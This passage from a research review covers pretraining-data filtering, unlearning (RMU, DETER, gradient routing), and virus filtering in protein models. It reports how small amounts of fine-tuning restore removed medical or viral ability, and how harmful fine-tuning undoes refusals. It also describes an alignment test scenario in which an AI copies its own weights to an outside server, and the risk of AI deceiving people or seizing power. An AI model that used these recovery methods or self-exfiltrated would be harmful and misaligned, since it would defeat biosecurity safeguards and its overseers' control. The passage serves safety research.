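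The exact ratio of 7,000 is probably not very reliable, because it would require extending the line well beyond the smallest model the researchers trained. They gave larger models proportionally more text, so training compute grows roughly with the square of the number of parameters. By that estimate, their smallest unfiltered model, with 61 million parameters, used about 1/900 of the compute of the largest.

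More importantly for open weights, the slowdown compares models trained from scratch, so it doesn't directly measure how much training it takes to recover the removed knowledge. An attacker starts with a model that already handles English and general science, and can train it on medical text alone. Glarou and Jaggi tested this on a model with 1.03 billion parameters to which they had applied token removal. After fine-tuning on 230,000 tokens of medical papers, about 0.001% of the number of tokens used in pretraining, the model predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model.

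The slowdown is more useful for comparing filters. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became about ten times less effective when they started it 40% of the way through pretraining. A developer who filters only the last stage of training would lose most of the benefit.

### RMU and the fine-tuning test

Rathi and Radford also ran a fine-tuning test that compared filtering with a method called representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced both RMU, at first called CUT, and the WMDP exam.

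RMU takes a finished model and scrambles its internal state whenever it reads text on the unwanted subject. It trains a few layers to make this quantity small:

$$\lVert h(x_f) - c\,u \rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert h(x_r) - h_0(x_r) \rVert^2$$

Here *h* is the model's internal state at a chosen layer, and *h*₀ is the state at the same layer in a frozen copy of the original model. The first term pushes the state for unwanted text, *x_f*, towards a vector of length *c* in a random direction *u*, which leaves later layers with little useful information. The second term keeps the state for other text, *x_r*, close to its original value, and α sets that term's weight. Unlike circuit breaking, RMU uses the same direction for all unwanted text.

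Li and colleagues proposed RMU mainly for companies that keep their weights private. A user who got past such a model's refusals would still be unable to get the dangerous knowledge from it. Fine-tuning by someone who has the weights is a harsher test than RMU would face in most of its intended uses.

In that test, Rathi and Radford fine-tuned each model on papers from PubMed, a database of biomedical research, until it predicted medical text as well as the unfiltered model. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained with token removal needed 13 times as many tokens as the RMU model, the one trained with loss masking needed three times as many, and the one trained with document filtering needed 1.5 times as many.

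Before fine-tuning, the RMU model looked the safest of all, with a medical loss about three times that of the token-removal model. Most of that gap disappeared within a couple of steps of fine-tuning.

Document filtering had a much smaller lead over unlearning here than it had over circuit breaking in the Deep Ignorance study. One study measured exam scores and the other measured loss. Deep Ignorance also used a filter set to catch nearly everything, while Rathi and Radford balanced missed documents against false alarms, so more of the subject probably got through theirs.

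### Teaching a filtered model to refuse

A developer may want a model both to lack dangerous knowledge and to refuse questions about it. These aims could conflict, because a model that has never read about a subject might not recognise questions on it. To test this, Rathi and Radford trained their 1.8-billion-parameter chat models to refuse common health questions but answer ordinary requests, then gave them new examples of both.

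The model trained with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary requests. The model trained with loss masking refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered one. The document-filtered model generalised badly, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

The researchers' explanation is that refusal training is easy for a filtered model because it only has to distinguish words it has been trained on from words it hasn't, which doesn't require understanding medicine. They contrast this with toxic language, where the individual words are familiar and only their use is objectionable.

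The researchers checked the idea by training simple classifiers on the models' internal states. Filtered models separated medical from non-medical tokens almost as well as the unfiltered model did, and the gap was smaller in larger models. But in a test on small models, token filtering made it harder to tell neurology from infectious disease. A developer could therefore teach such a model to refuse medical questions in general, but would have trouble teaching it to treat two branches of medicine differently.

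The explanation also suggests why document filtering did badly. Document filtering leaves scattered medical words in the training text, so there is no clean boundary between familiar and unfamiliar words. The explanation also fits the weaker result for loss masking, if the effect depends on whether the model has read a word at all. These are guesses, however, and document filtering did slightly better when the researchers trained the models to refuse with a single special token instead of a sentence.

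The refusal training used supervised fine-tuning on example refusals, so the experiment doesn't show how filtering would interact with DPO or RLHF. It also didn't measure how long the refusals would survive further training. Earlier results on chat models suggest that a third party could remove them cheaply, but unlike those chat models, this model would still know very little medicine.

### Training against the subject during pretraining

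Filtering gives the model no instruction about how to behave on the missing subject. Glarou and Jaggi therefore put some of the discarded documents to use in a method they call DETER. Most of the time, the model trains normally on filtered text. At regular intervals, it takes one step in the opposite direction on medical text, which makes its predictions worse. Leaving out the optimiser's use of past gradients, the two kinds of step are

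$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla \ell(\theta; B) \qquad \text{(ordinary step)}$$

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + c\,\eta\,\nabla \ell(\theta; B_F) \qquad \text{(suppression step)}$$

Here θ is the model's weights, ℓ the prediction loss, η the learning rate, *B* a batch of filtered text and *B_F* a batch of medical text. The factor *c* makes suppression steps larger than ordinary ones. If the model gives "insulin" a probability of 40% in a medical sentence, its loss on that word is 0.92. Suppression might lower the probability to 5%, which raises the loss to 3.0. Suppression doesn't specify which word the model should predict instead.

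In the main experiments, Glarou and Jaggi took one suppression step for every 50 ordinary steps, with *c* set to 5, or 3 for the largest model. For filtering, they removed 20% of the corpus, including 99% of the medical documents but also many harmless ones. For suppression, they used only the most clearly medical quarter of the removed text, because suppressing a harmless document would train the model against something useful.

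The optimiser keeps a running record of past gradients, and the researchers found that suppression steps need a separate record from ordinary training steps. When the two shared a record, the model seemed to have lost far more medical knowledge, but the first few steps of fine-tuning restored nearly all of the difference. Sharing a record also badly damaged the model's knowledge of biology. Keeping separate records takes more memory, and the suppression steps add about 2% to the compute.

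The researchers measured how many PubMed tokens each model had to be fine-tuned on to match an unfiltered model's loss on other PubMed papers. The table gives these counts in millions. The researchers applied RMU to the document-filtered model, so the RMU column shows what unlearning adds to document filtering.

| Parameters | Document filtering | Token removal | Document filtering and RMU | DETER | DETER ÷ document filtering |
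|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 3.1 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 4.1 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 | 13.5 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 | 20.4 |

Researchers disagree about how model size affects the amount of fine-tuning needed to recover removed knowledge. In this study, the effect depended on the removal method. As the models grew, the amount needed fell slightly for document filtering but rose more than fivefold for DETER. The largest model had a different suppression setting from the others, so the change in DETER's result between the two largest models is less certain.

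DETER's advantage seems to come from acting during pretraining. When Glarou and Jaggi instead trained a finished 521-million-parameter model against the same medical documents, with an added penalty to protect its other abilities, relearning the medical knowledge took only 1.06 times as many tokens as after filtering alone. Training against the documents throughout pretraining raised the figure to 13.5 times. The researchers don't know whether this is because the model retains less medical knowledge or because it organises that knowledge in a way that slows relearning.

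DETER's side effects were moderate. The researchers measured knowledge by the probability the model gave to each token of the correct answer to a question. At 1.03 billion parameters, DETER typically reduced that probability to about 1/60 of the unfiltered model's for medical questions, 55% for biology and 85% for other subjects. Document filtering alone reduced it to 28% for medicine and 64% for biology, so DETER did some further damage to biology, though far less than to medicine.

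### Twenty times almost nothing

At 1.03 billion parameters, undoing DETER took 2.09 million tokens and undoing document filtering took about 0.10 million, which makes DETER roughly 20 times as durable. But the researchers pretrained the model on about 20 tokens per parameter, or 20.6 billion in all. As a share of that,

$$\frac{2.09 \text{ million}}{20.6 \text{ billion}} \approx 0.0001 = 0.01\%$$

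Each fine-tuning step used 40,960 tokens, so the attack on DETER took about 51 steps and the attack on document filtering took two or three. A ratio based on so few steps can't be very precise. Document filtering also failed almost immediately, so a defense that lasts 20 times as long may still fail quickly.

As with TAR, the developer has to do much more work than the attacker. If suppression batches are as large as ordinary ones, DETER processes about 410 million tokens of medical text during pretraining, roughly 200 times as many as the attacker needs. Glarou and Jaggi describe these attack budgets as small in absolute terms.

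### Predicting papers and knowing medicine

These token counts are far smaller than those in the Deep Ignorance tests, probably partly because predicting medical papers is easier to relearn than answering medical questions.

Glarou and Jaggi's own data support this. They tested the models on medical questions before fine-tuning, and again as soon as each one matched the unfiltered model on PubMed papers. For the 521-million-parameter models, the table shows how far each model's loss on the correct answers exceeded the unfiltered model's. Zero would mean full recovery.

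| Method | PubMed tokens used | Extra loss before fine-tuning | Extra loss once PubMed loss matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.12 million | 1.37 | 1.54 |
| Token removal | 0.18 million | 2.64 | 2.34 |
| Document filtering and RMU | 0.16 million | 5.35 | 1.63 |
| DETER | 1.58 million | 5.33 | 2.32 |

After the attack, the document-filtered model counted as recovered, but it was slightly worse at medical questions than before. It typically gave each token of the correct answer about a fifth of the probability that the unfiltered model did. A few training steps on medical papers had taught it to predict papers but nothing that helped with the questions. For every method, recovering the ability to answer medical questions therefore takes more training than the first table suggests.

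Some of the remaining gap may be due to damage from fine-tuning rather than missing knowledge, because scores on unrelated subjects also got worse. An attacker might also get better results by training on questions and answers as well as papers.

How the methods compare also depends on the test. When the researchers continued the attacks on the two largest models, up to 0.08% of pretraining, DETER stayed ahead of document filtering on medical questions but had lost its lead over token removal by the end. Measured by PubMed loss at 1.03 billion parameters, however, DETER had taken nine times as many tokens to undo as token removal.

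Small models limit the evidence in other ways. Glarou and Jaggi used loss partly because models this small can score close to chance on exams even without filtering, which leaves little room to measure recovery. Rathi and Radford, like O'Brien, suspect that filtering could become less effective in sufficiently capable models, which might learn a subject from the few examples a filter misses. Medical text is also plentiful on the web, so these experiments can't test whether scarce data would slow an attacker.

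### Confining knowledge to removable parts

Another group of methods lets the model learn the unwanted subject but aims to confine that knowledge to weights the developer can delete. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) proposed the basic technique in *Gradient Routing*. In ordinary training, any example can change any weight. Gradient routing blocks some of those changes depending on the example's subject, so that text on a chosen subject updates mainly a chosen set of weights. The developer removes those weights after training.

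The method's main advantage is that it can work even when some labels are missing. In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to a single position in the model's internal state. Related words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento" became associated with the same position, although nobody had labelled them, an effect the researchers call absorption. If absorption also works for dangerous subjects, an unlabelled document would mostly change weights that the developer will later delete, whereas the model learns normally from any document that a filter misses.

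In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), Shilov, Cloud and colleagues measured how well absorption works by training a small model on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the language to remove. They left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen about 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% as many.

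They then tried to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. They reserved a small part of each layer for biology and set it to zero after training. Fine-tuning the model until its loss on biology articles matched an ordinary model's took 92 million tokens of biology text. It took the same number for a model whose training data had been strictly filtered to remove biology, medicine, chemistry and environmental science. It took 85 million when the filter removed only biology, and 13 million with RMU.

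The method was therefore no more durable than strict filtering, but it preserved more knowledge of neighbouring subjects. Shilov and colleagues estimate that it made training on general knowledge 5% to 6% less efficient. Recovery also took far more training in their study than in Glarou and Jaggi's, at about 2.5% of pretraining for the strict filter, even though both studies used loss as the endpoint. The models, subjects, texts and attack settings all differed, so the amount of training needed for recovery in one study is a poor guide to the amount needed in another.

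In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) added a separate small module for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Text on a subject always trains that subject's module but only sometimes trains the shared weights. A developer can then delete any combination of modules from one trained model. To produce five such versions by filtering, the developer would have to pretrain five times.

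Across models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, deleting the modules gave results close to those of filtering. When the researchers withheld half of the labels, the modules did better than filtering. The model with its modules deleted predicted text on the removed subjects about as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, compared with 85% for a model trained on filtered text. The fine-tuning test used only about 500,000 tokens, and Roland and colleagues expect a larger attack to recover some of the knowledge, as it does with filtering.

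A company that runs its own model could switch modules on for approved users and off for everyone else. With open weights, anyone could switch a module back on, so the developer would have to delete it before release. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) extends the technique to behavior. For knowledge, Roland and colleagues don't yet know whether instruction tuning or RLHF would strengthen or weaken the separation between modules. Most chat models go through at least one of these before release.

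## Removing viral proteins from biological models

Data filtering is also the main safeguard for open-weight models that learn from protein or DNA sequences instead of text. Some developers leave out viruses so that nobody can use the models to design dangerous ones. In October 2026, Maiwald and colleagues tested this safeguard by training protein models with and without viral data. Filtering made the models worse at viral proteins, but less than $80 of computing restored almost all of the lost performance.

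### Language models for proteins and DNA

A protein is a chain of amino acids. There are 20 common kinds, so biologists can write a protein as a string of letters, and a protein language model learns from millions of these strings. In masked language modelling, the training program hides some of the letters and the model predicts them from the rest. Biohub is a non-profit research organisation that publishes the ESM family of protein models. Its *ESM Cambrian* compares masked language modelling to filling the gaps in "To … or not to …". Evolution tends to discard changes that stop a protein from working, so the surviving sequences carry information about how proteins fold and what they do. A model can learn some of this without data on protein shapes.

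Researchers use such models to predict structures, estimate the effects of mutations and design new proteins. Evo 2 does similar work with DNA, which has four letters. It predicts the next letter, much as a chatbot predicts the next token, and was trained on about 9 trillion letters, according to the commentary *The time window before biological AI spreads*.

### Why developers left out viruses

An accurate model of viral proteins could help someone design a vaccine or alter a virus so that it escapes immunity. Refusal training can't separate these uses in a model like ESM-2, because the user enters a string of amino acids and gets back probabilities, without ever making a request that the model could refuse. Developers have therefore relied mainly on choosing the training data.

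Evo 2's developers removed the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (a group that includes animals, plants and fungi) from its training data. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025) quotes their aim of ensuring that the open model "did not disseminate the capability to manipulate and design pathogenic human viruses". Biohub's *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1* describes similar filtering for ESM3-open, a model that can design proteins from a partial description. Its developers removed viral data, some proteins from organisms on a US government list of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and potentially harmful keywords that describe what a protein does.

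Other developers have kept viruses in their training data. *Protein Set Transformer* describes a model trained specifically on viruses. Its developers judged the risk to be low, partly because only 0.2% of those viruses infect humans.

Excluding viral data made both Evo 2 and ESM3-open worse at tasks involving viruses, but that doesn't show how well this effect holds up under further training. Black and colleagues fine-tuned Evo 2 on some of the excluded data and partly restored its ability to make predictions about viruses it had never seen. They had no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so they couldn't tell how much of the lost ability had returned.

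### Filtered models and their twins

Maiwald and colleagues solved this problem by training their own models from scratch. They used the design of ESM-2, an open-weight protein model from 2023, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. For each size they trained an unfiltered model and several filtered ones.

Each filter removed everything that the narrower ones did. The narrowest removed proteins from viruses that infect humans, which made up 0.11% of the entries. The next removed proteins from all viruses that infect eukaryotes, and the third removed those from all viruses. The widest also removed proteins from other organisms that are closely related to viral ones, for a total of 4.8% of the entries. At 3 billion parameters, the researchers trained only the unfiltered model and the two with the widest filters.

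They tested the models in three ways. One test was filling in hidden amino acids, scored by prediction loss. Another was predicting which mutations damage a protein. A common way to get such a prediction is to hide one position and compare two probabilities:

$$s = \log p(\text{new}) - \log p(\text{original})$$

If the model gives the original amino acid a probability of 40%, a replacement with 20% scores −0.69 and one with 2% scores −3.00. The model therefore ranks the second mutation as more damaging. The researchers compared such rankings with laboratory measurements using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if the two orders are identical and around 0 if unrelated. If a model ranks four mutations correctly except for swapping two neighbours, the correlation is 0.8.

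The last test checked whether the model's internal state contains information about a protein's folded shape, even if its ordinary output doesn't reveal it. The researchers trained a simple classifier to predict from that internal state which amino acids, though far apart on the chain, touch once the protein folds.

### What filtering removed

At 650 million parameters, the widest filter raised the loss on viral proteins by 0.161, so the model typically gave the correct amino acid about 15% less probability than the same model trained on unfiltered data. The narrowest filter removed only 1/42 as many entries but still raised the loss by 0.102, or about 10% less probability for the correct amino acid. Loss on non-viral proteins changed by less than 0.01 at every model size.

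Removing all viral proteins reduced performance more in bigger models. Accuracy at predicting contacts in viral proteins fell by 1.6 percentage points at 150 million parameters and by 2.8 points at 3 billion. For mutations, the drop was statistically clear only in the two largest models, where the correlation fell by 0.068 and 0.124.

The gap widened because the unfiltered models improved more with size than the filtered ones did. Between the smallest and largest unfiltered models, the mutation score for viral proteins rose by 0.196. With all viral proteins removed from the training data, it rose by 0.071, or 36% as much, though this is a rough estimate with a confidence interval from 13% to 60%. On non-viral proteins, the two gains were almost identical, at 0.232 and 0.231. Making a model larger can therefore still improve it somewhat on viruses, even when its training data contains no viral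 proteins.

The effect behind these averages was also very uneven. In the 3-billion-parameter model, one family of viruses accounted for about three quarters of the measured increase in loss, and it was the only family for which the researchers could be confident that mutation predictions had got worse. The unfiltered models happened to perform best on this family, so filtering could reduce performance more there.

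Filtering can remove only what a model would otherwise have learned, and ESM-2 is relatively poor at viral proteins. Bigot, Bhasin and colleagues (2026), in *Viral Proteins Reveal Geometry of Protein Language Models*, also found that the benefits of model size vary between viral families. Filtering might therefore remove more from a model that is better at viral proteins. Maiwald and colleagues also stopped training earlier than ESM-2's developers did, while the gap on viral proteins was still growing, so their results may understate filtering's effect on a fully trained model.

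### Recovery for less than $80

The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the excluded material until they matched their unfiltered counterparts. The table gives the computation required, in exaFLOPs (10¹⁸ arithmetic operations each). The results are ranges because the researchers tested the models only at intervals.

| Parameters | Filling in amino acids | Predicting mutation effects |
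|---|---|---|
| 8 and 35 million | under 0.04 | under 0.15 |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 | under 0.15 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | 0.6–1.2 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 | 4.8–7.1 |

The case needing the most computation, 14 to 24 exaFLOPs, takes 12 to 20 hours on a single H100 processor, which costs $47 to $79 at $4 an hour. Pretraining the same model takes roughly 5,700 exaFLOPs, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter for each token, so recovery took 0.25% to 0.42% as much computation. The low mutation figures for models of 150 million parameters or fewer are weak evidence about durability, since filtering had not clearly lowered those scores.

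Recovery slightly weakened the models on non-viral proteins, which would matter little to an attacker interested in viruses. At 650 million parameters, loss on non-viral proteins rose by 0.011 to 0.026, which corresponds to 1% to 3% less probability on the correct amino acid.

Recovery went beyond matching the unfiltered models' scores. When Maiwald and colleagues trained a recovered 3-billion-parameter model and its unfiltered twin further on laboratory measurements of mutations, the two finished within 0.005 of each other. The match was not perfect, since on some individual sets of measurements the fine-tuned models differed from their twins by up to 0.136. In Glarou and Jaggi's medical experiments, by contrast, filtered models that had caught up at predicting the text of papers were still much worse at answering questions.

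Even benign fine-tuning, on measurements of non-viral proteins, closed 63% of the gap between a filtered model and its unfiltered twin on one set of viral tests and 33% on another. The training probably taught the model more about mutations in general. When both models received this training, the gap on the first set narrowed only from about 0.12 to 0.09, so most of the disadvantage from filtering remained.

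### Does size make recovery harder?

If larger models were harder to restore, filtering might become a strong safeguard as biological models grow. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models needed a larger share of pretraining to recover on the fill-in test. But *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* found that, for medical text, larger language models needed a smaller share.

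Part of the disagreement may come from how much pretraining each model received. The protein models all trained on about 315 billion tokens, whatever their size. Rathi and Radford used compute-optimal training, which gives a larger model proportionally more text. Suppose a filter always takes 10 million tokens to undo. If every model trains on the same amount of text, those 10 million tokens are the same share of pretraining at every size. If a model ten times larger gets ten times as much text, the share is a tenth as large, even though the attacker still needs 10 million tokens.

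The protein results look different when adjusted for this. The computation needed for recovery rose 9 to 16 times from the 150-million-parameter model to the 650-million-parameter one. Each token takes about four times as much computation in the larger model, so the number of tokens needed rose roughly two to four times, while the model grew 4.3 times. If the pretraining data had grown in proportion to the model, the share would have fallen slightly here too, assuming the change in pretraining didn't affect how many tokens recovery needed.

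The trend is also uncertain at the largest size. A token takes 4.1 times as much computation at 3 billion parameters as at 650 million. If both models needed the same number of tokens, the larger one would take 17 to 19 exaFLOPs, near the middle of the measured range of 14 to 24. The results therefore show a clear rise in total computation, but no clear rise in the number of tokens between these two sizes. Each combination of size and filter was also trained only once.

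Maiwald and colleagues had expected larger models to need fewer tokens because they learn faster. The larger models did learn faster, but filtering had also left them further behind their counterparts trained on unfiltered data, and that wider gap outweighed the faster learning. This can't fully explain the disagreement, since filtering also left larger language models further behind.

How long filtering lasts may also depend on the type of model. Filtering leaves a language model with English and a good deal of biology, and leaves a larger model with more of both, which could help it relearn medicine. Protein models seem to have less to build on. When the researchers removed only some viral families, performance on the others hardly changed, so learning one family apparently helps little with another.

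Both studies also compared each filtered model with an unfiltered one of the same size, so larger filtered models had to match a higher standard. Someone trying to misuse a model would care more about reaching a fixed level of ability, and a large filtered model might reach it with less training than a small one. Neither study measured this. The tests also differ, because a language model can lower its loss on medical papers partly by learning how they are written, and protein sequences have no real equivalent of writing style.

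Maiwald and colleagues suggest that the cost could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. The largest version of the newest open ESM model, which Biohub (2026) announced in May, has 6 billion parameters and took 2.37 × 10²³ operations to train, according to Biohub's *ESMC 6B*. That is about 42 times as many as the 3-billion-parameter models in the filtering study took. If a filtered model like it needed the same share of pretraining for recovery, the computing would cost about $2,000 to $3,300, which would put off a casual user but not an organised group.

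### Data, skill and access

Maiwald and colleagues call filtering "moderately effective" because it made the models worse on viruses but not on other proteins, though the models kept much of their ability on viruses. They say filtering is not durable because anyone with the relevant data and a modest budget can reverse it.

Their price covers only computing, not finding and preparing sequences. They consider this omission reasonable for protein models because most of the relevant data is public, but for the Deep Ignorance models, finding suitable text may be the main obstacle.

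Restricting data could still help, because these models generalise poorly from one viral family to another. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning Evo 2 easily improved its predictions for close relatives of the viruses in the new data, but worked much less well for more distant ones. An attacker would therefore probably need data on the right family. Controls could block access to newly collected sequences, but not to copies that people have already downloaded from public databases.

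The expertise an attacker would need is harder to estimate. They would have to train the model, recognise which of its predictions were good and do the laboratory work. The tests measure how well a model predicts viral proteins, but no benchmark yet converts these scores into a risk of harm. AI agents might supply some of the computing skill an attacker lacks. RAND, a research institute, has examined how well agents choose biological tools and operate two of them, including ESM3.

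A developer can also control access to the model, which Maiwald and colleagues say may be necessary. The web server for AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures, does not accept certain viral proteins, and Biohub screens for controlled pathogens and toxins on its own platform. But Biohub also publishes the weights of ESMC 6B, which people can run without the screening. Filtering a new model also does not affect older ones. The original ESM-2 was trained on viral proteins and is still available to download, so anyone who finds it good enough can use it instead of a filtered successor.

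## Pretraining text that shapes conduct: toxic language and stories about AI

Developers also filter pretraining text to change how a model behaves, usually by removing insults, threats and obscenity. This has worked less well than filtering out knowledge. In some experiments it made models harder to correct later, and adding chosen text changed their conduct more than removing text did. Few researchers have fine-tuned the models afterwards, so it is less clear how long such changes last.

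### Filtering toxic text

C4, a widely used web corpus, leaves out every page that contained a word from a list of obscenities. Filters like this became common before anyone had carefully measured their effects. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) measured them by training 28 models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, on different selections of text. The study identified toxic documents with Perspective, an automatic tool that scores text from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be toxic, and tried cut-offs from 0.95 down to 0.3.

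Models trained on the filtered text produced less toxic language, but they were worse at answering questions in most subjects. They were also worse at recognising toxic language, which makes them less useful for moderating comments on a website.

Filtering out toxic documents also removes well-written text, which may explain part of the loss. In the corpora that Longpre and colleagues studied, highly toxic documents had higher text quality on average than the least toxic ones, and books were unusually toxic but also unusually readable. Filtering out low-quality text made models better at most tasks but also more toxic.

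The researchers fine-tuned every model on each question-answering and toxicity-recognition task before testing it, so the loss of ability persisted through at least that much further training.

### Why toxic text can help

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) suspected that removing toxic text also makes a model harder to correct. They trained one-billion-parameter models on about 20 billion tokens of C4 and added posts from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive language. They kept the amount of C4 text constant and varied the share of 4chan text from 0% to 25%.

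Their explanation concerns how models store concepts. A model seems to represent many concepts as directions in its internal state, and it has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions must overlap. Li and colleagues measure a concept's overlap, or entanglement, as

$$E_i = \max_{j \neq i} \lvert v_i \cdot v_j \rvert$$

Here *v_i* is the concept's direction and *v_j* the direction of any other concept, each with length 1. The measure is 0 if *v_i* is at right angles to all the other directions and 1 if it lies along the same line as one of them. If toxicity overlaps with medical language at 0.8, pushing the model's state 10 units away from toxicity also moves it 8 units along the medical direction, which could worsen its answers about medicine. With an overlap of 0.3, it moves 3 units along that direction.

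In a toy model with 12 features and only four dimensions, a feature that was rare in the training data was more entangled than the others, and the difference shrank as the researchers added data about it. If toxicity works the same way, a model trained on a fair amount of abuse should represent toxicity more separately from other features. The language models provide modest evidence for this. Simple classifiers using the internal states of the model trained on 25% 4chan text were only about one percentage point better on average at detecting toxic language, though the best of them improved more.

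The effect on later corrections was much larger. The table shows how toxic Perspective rated the models' continuations of 3,000 prompts, on a scale from 0 to 100. Steering means pushing a model's internal state away from the toxic direction while it runs.

| Treatment | Trained on C4 only | Trained with 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
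| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |

The model trained with 4chan text was more toxic than the model trained on C4 alone before treatment, but less toxic after every treatment. DPO lowered its score by 22 points, compared with less than 3 for the C4-only model. Strong steering did more damage to its general ability to predict text, but weak steering did almost none and still left it less toxic than the C4-only model under strong steering. Once 4chan text exceeded 10% of the training data, steering began to work less well.

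Someone who downloads the weights can run the model without steering, which leaves them with the more toxic of the two models. The DPO result matters more for open-weight releases because DPO changes the weights. But Li and colleagues didn't fine-tune the DPO models further. If later training undid the correction, the developer would have released a model trained on more toxic text, with no remaining control on its toxicity.

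### Safety Pretraining

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) did test their models after further training, but only after training on harmless data. They scored web text from 0 (safe) to 5 and pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different mixtures of it. Each model then received the same chat training, which included examples of refusals, and complied with almost no harmful requests. The researchers next fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems and measured how often harmful requests succeeded.

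| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only text scored 0 | 43.8% |
| Plus rewritten versions of text scored 1 to 3 | 33.6% |
| Plus dialogues refusing requests based on text scored 4 or 5 | 25.1% |
| Plus lessons explaining why such requests are harmful | 20.0% |

The rewriting kept the facts but presented them with care. For example, a web page about a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child.

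Training only on the safest text made the result five percentage points worse. Maini and colleagues think a model that has never seen unsafe material can't learn how to respond to it. But five points is a small difference between two separately trained models, so it is safer to conclude only that filtering alone didn't help.

They also tried inserting a special warning marker throughout unsafe passages during pretraining. The success rate after the mathematics training was then about 8%, compared with about 30% when the marker appeared only in the chat training data. Part of this gain may depend on a search method the researchers designed, which discards the half of the candidate continuations most likely to lead to the marker. Anyone running downloaded weights can switch that method off.

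The gains from the added text could come from showing the model refusals earlier, during pretraining, or simply from showing it more of them. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, extra refusal examples slowed the loss of refusals a little. Separating the two effects would require a model trained on the same refusals only during chat training.

### Harmful fine-tuning of the filtered model

O'Brien and colleagues, who built the Deep Ignorance models, ran a harsher test on two of the chat models released by Maini and colleagues. One was pretrained on unfiltered text and the other on text without toxic and harmful material. They fine-tuned both for 1,218 steps on harmful requests paired with compliant answers, then scored them on 250 new requests.

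The filtered model, with or without extra defenses, was only slightly more resistant on average, and it was substantially more vulnerable to prompts that contained several examples of compliance. By contrast, the models filtered for biology had still not caught up with their unfiltered counterpart after about eight times as many steps.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the difference is between knowledge and what they call propensities, such as being abusive or trying to comply with harmful requests. Precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, so a developer can remove the facts by removing those documents. But a model trained on text with few insults still learns the vocabulary for them, and a handful of examples can teach it to produce them.

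They present this as speculation and warn that results from models this small may not carry over to much larger ones. The idea does fit the failure with prompts, since text in a prompt can supply a pattern of behavior just as it can supply a missing fact. It is less informative about what happens when a developer adds text to shape conduct, the approach Maini and colleagues found more useful.

### Documents about AI

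Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested both approaches on a different kind of conduct in *Alignment Pretraining*. The web contains many stories, news articles and research papers about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. Because a language model predicts text, it might predict the behavior described in these texts when a prompt describes it as an AI. The researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment. A misaligned system acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it.

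They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each pretrained on about 550 billion tokens. The first used unfiltered text. For the second, they removed documents that matched a list of terms about AI, which made up 9.3% of the main corpus. The list included the names of AI companies and fictional machines, and it also matched many harmless documents about software and science. The last two models used the unfiltered text plus about 1% synthetic documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other. These documents included news articles, research papers, textbook chapters and film plots.

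The test consists of 4,174 questions, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. The synthetic documents described situations from 2,671 of them, and the researchers held back the other 1,503. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option. The last column gives results on the 2,671 questions after chat training, with a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) to be helpful, honest and harmless.

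| Pretraining text | Covered questions | Held-back questions | Covered questions, after chat training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Documents on badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Documents on well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

Filtering helped here, unlike in the experiments on toxic text, but adding documents about well-behaved AI helped much more. Doing both lowered the rate on the covered questions to 4% before chat training. Models trained with the added documents scored 2 to 4 percentage points lower on average on general ability tests.

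In another experiment, the researchers added public-domain fiction rewritten to include kind AI characters, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion. This worked far less well than the documents about specific dilemmas. Much of the fiction is plot and scenery, and it resembles the test questions less. The added documents also had little effect on answers to a questionnaire about broad personality traits, so their effect seems fairly narrow.

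### A choice between two answers

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from articles, podcasts and a textbook about AI safety. In one question, an AI that has come to prefer staying as it is finds a flaw that would let it copy its own weights to an outside server, and it can either use the flaw or report it. The researchers asked each question in eight formats, including both orders of the options.

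A model that guesses will choose the misaligned option half the time. So will one that always picks the first option, because each question appears in both orders. The unfiltered model scored 45% and had the strongest bias towards one position, so its score may be due more to guessing or position bias than to a tendency to behave badly.

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model recognises the aligned option for a share *k* of the questions and guesses on the rest. It then chooses the misaligned option at a rate of

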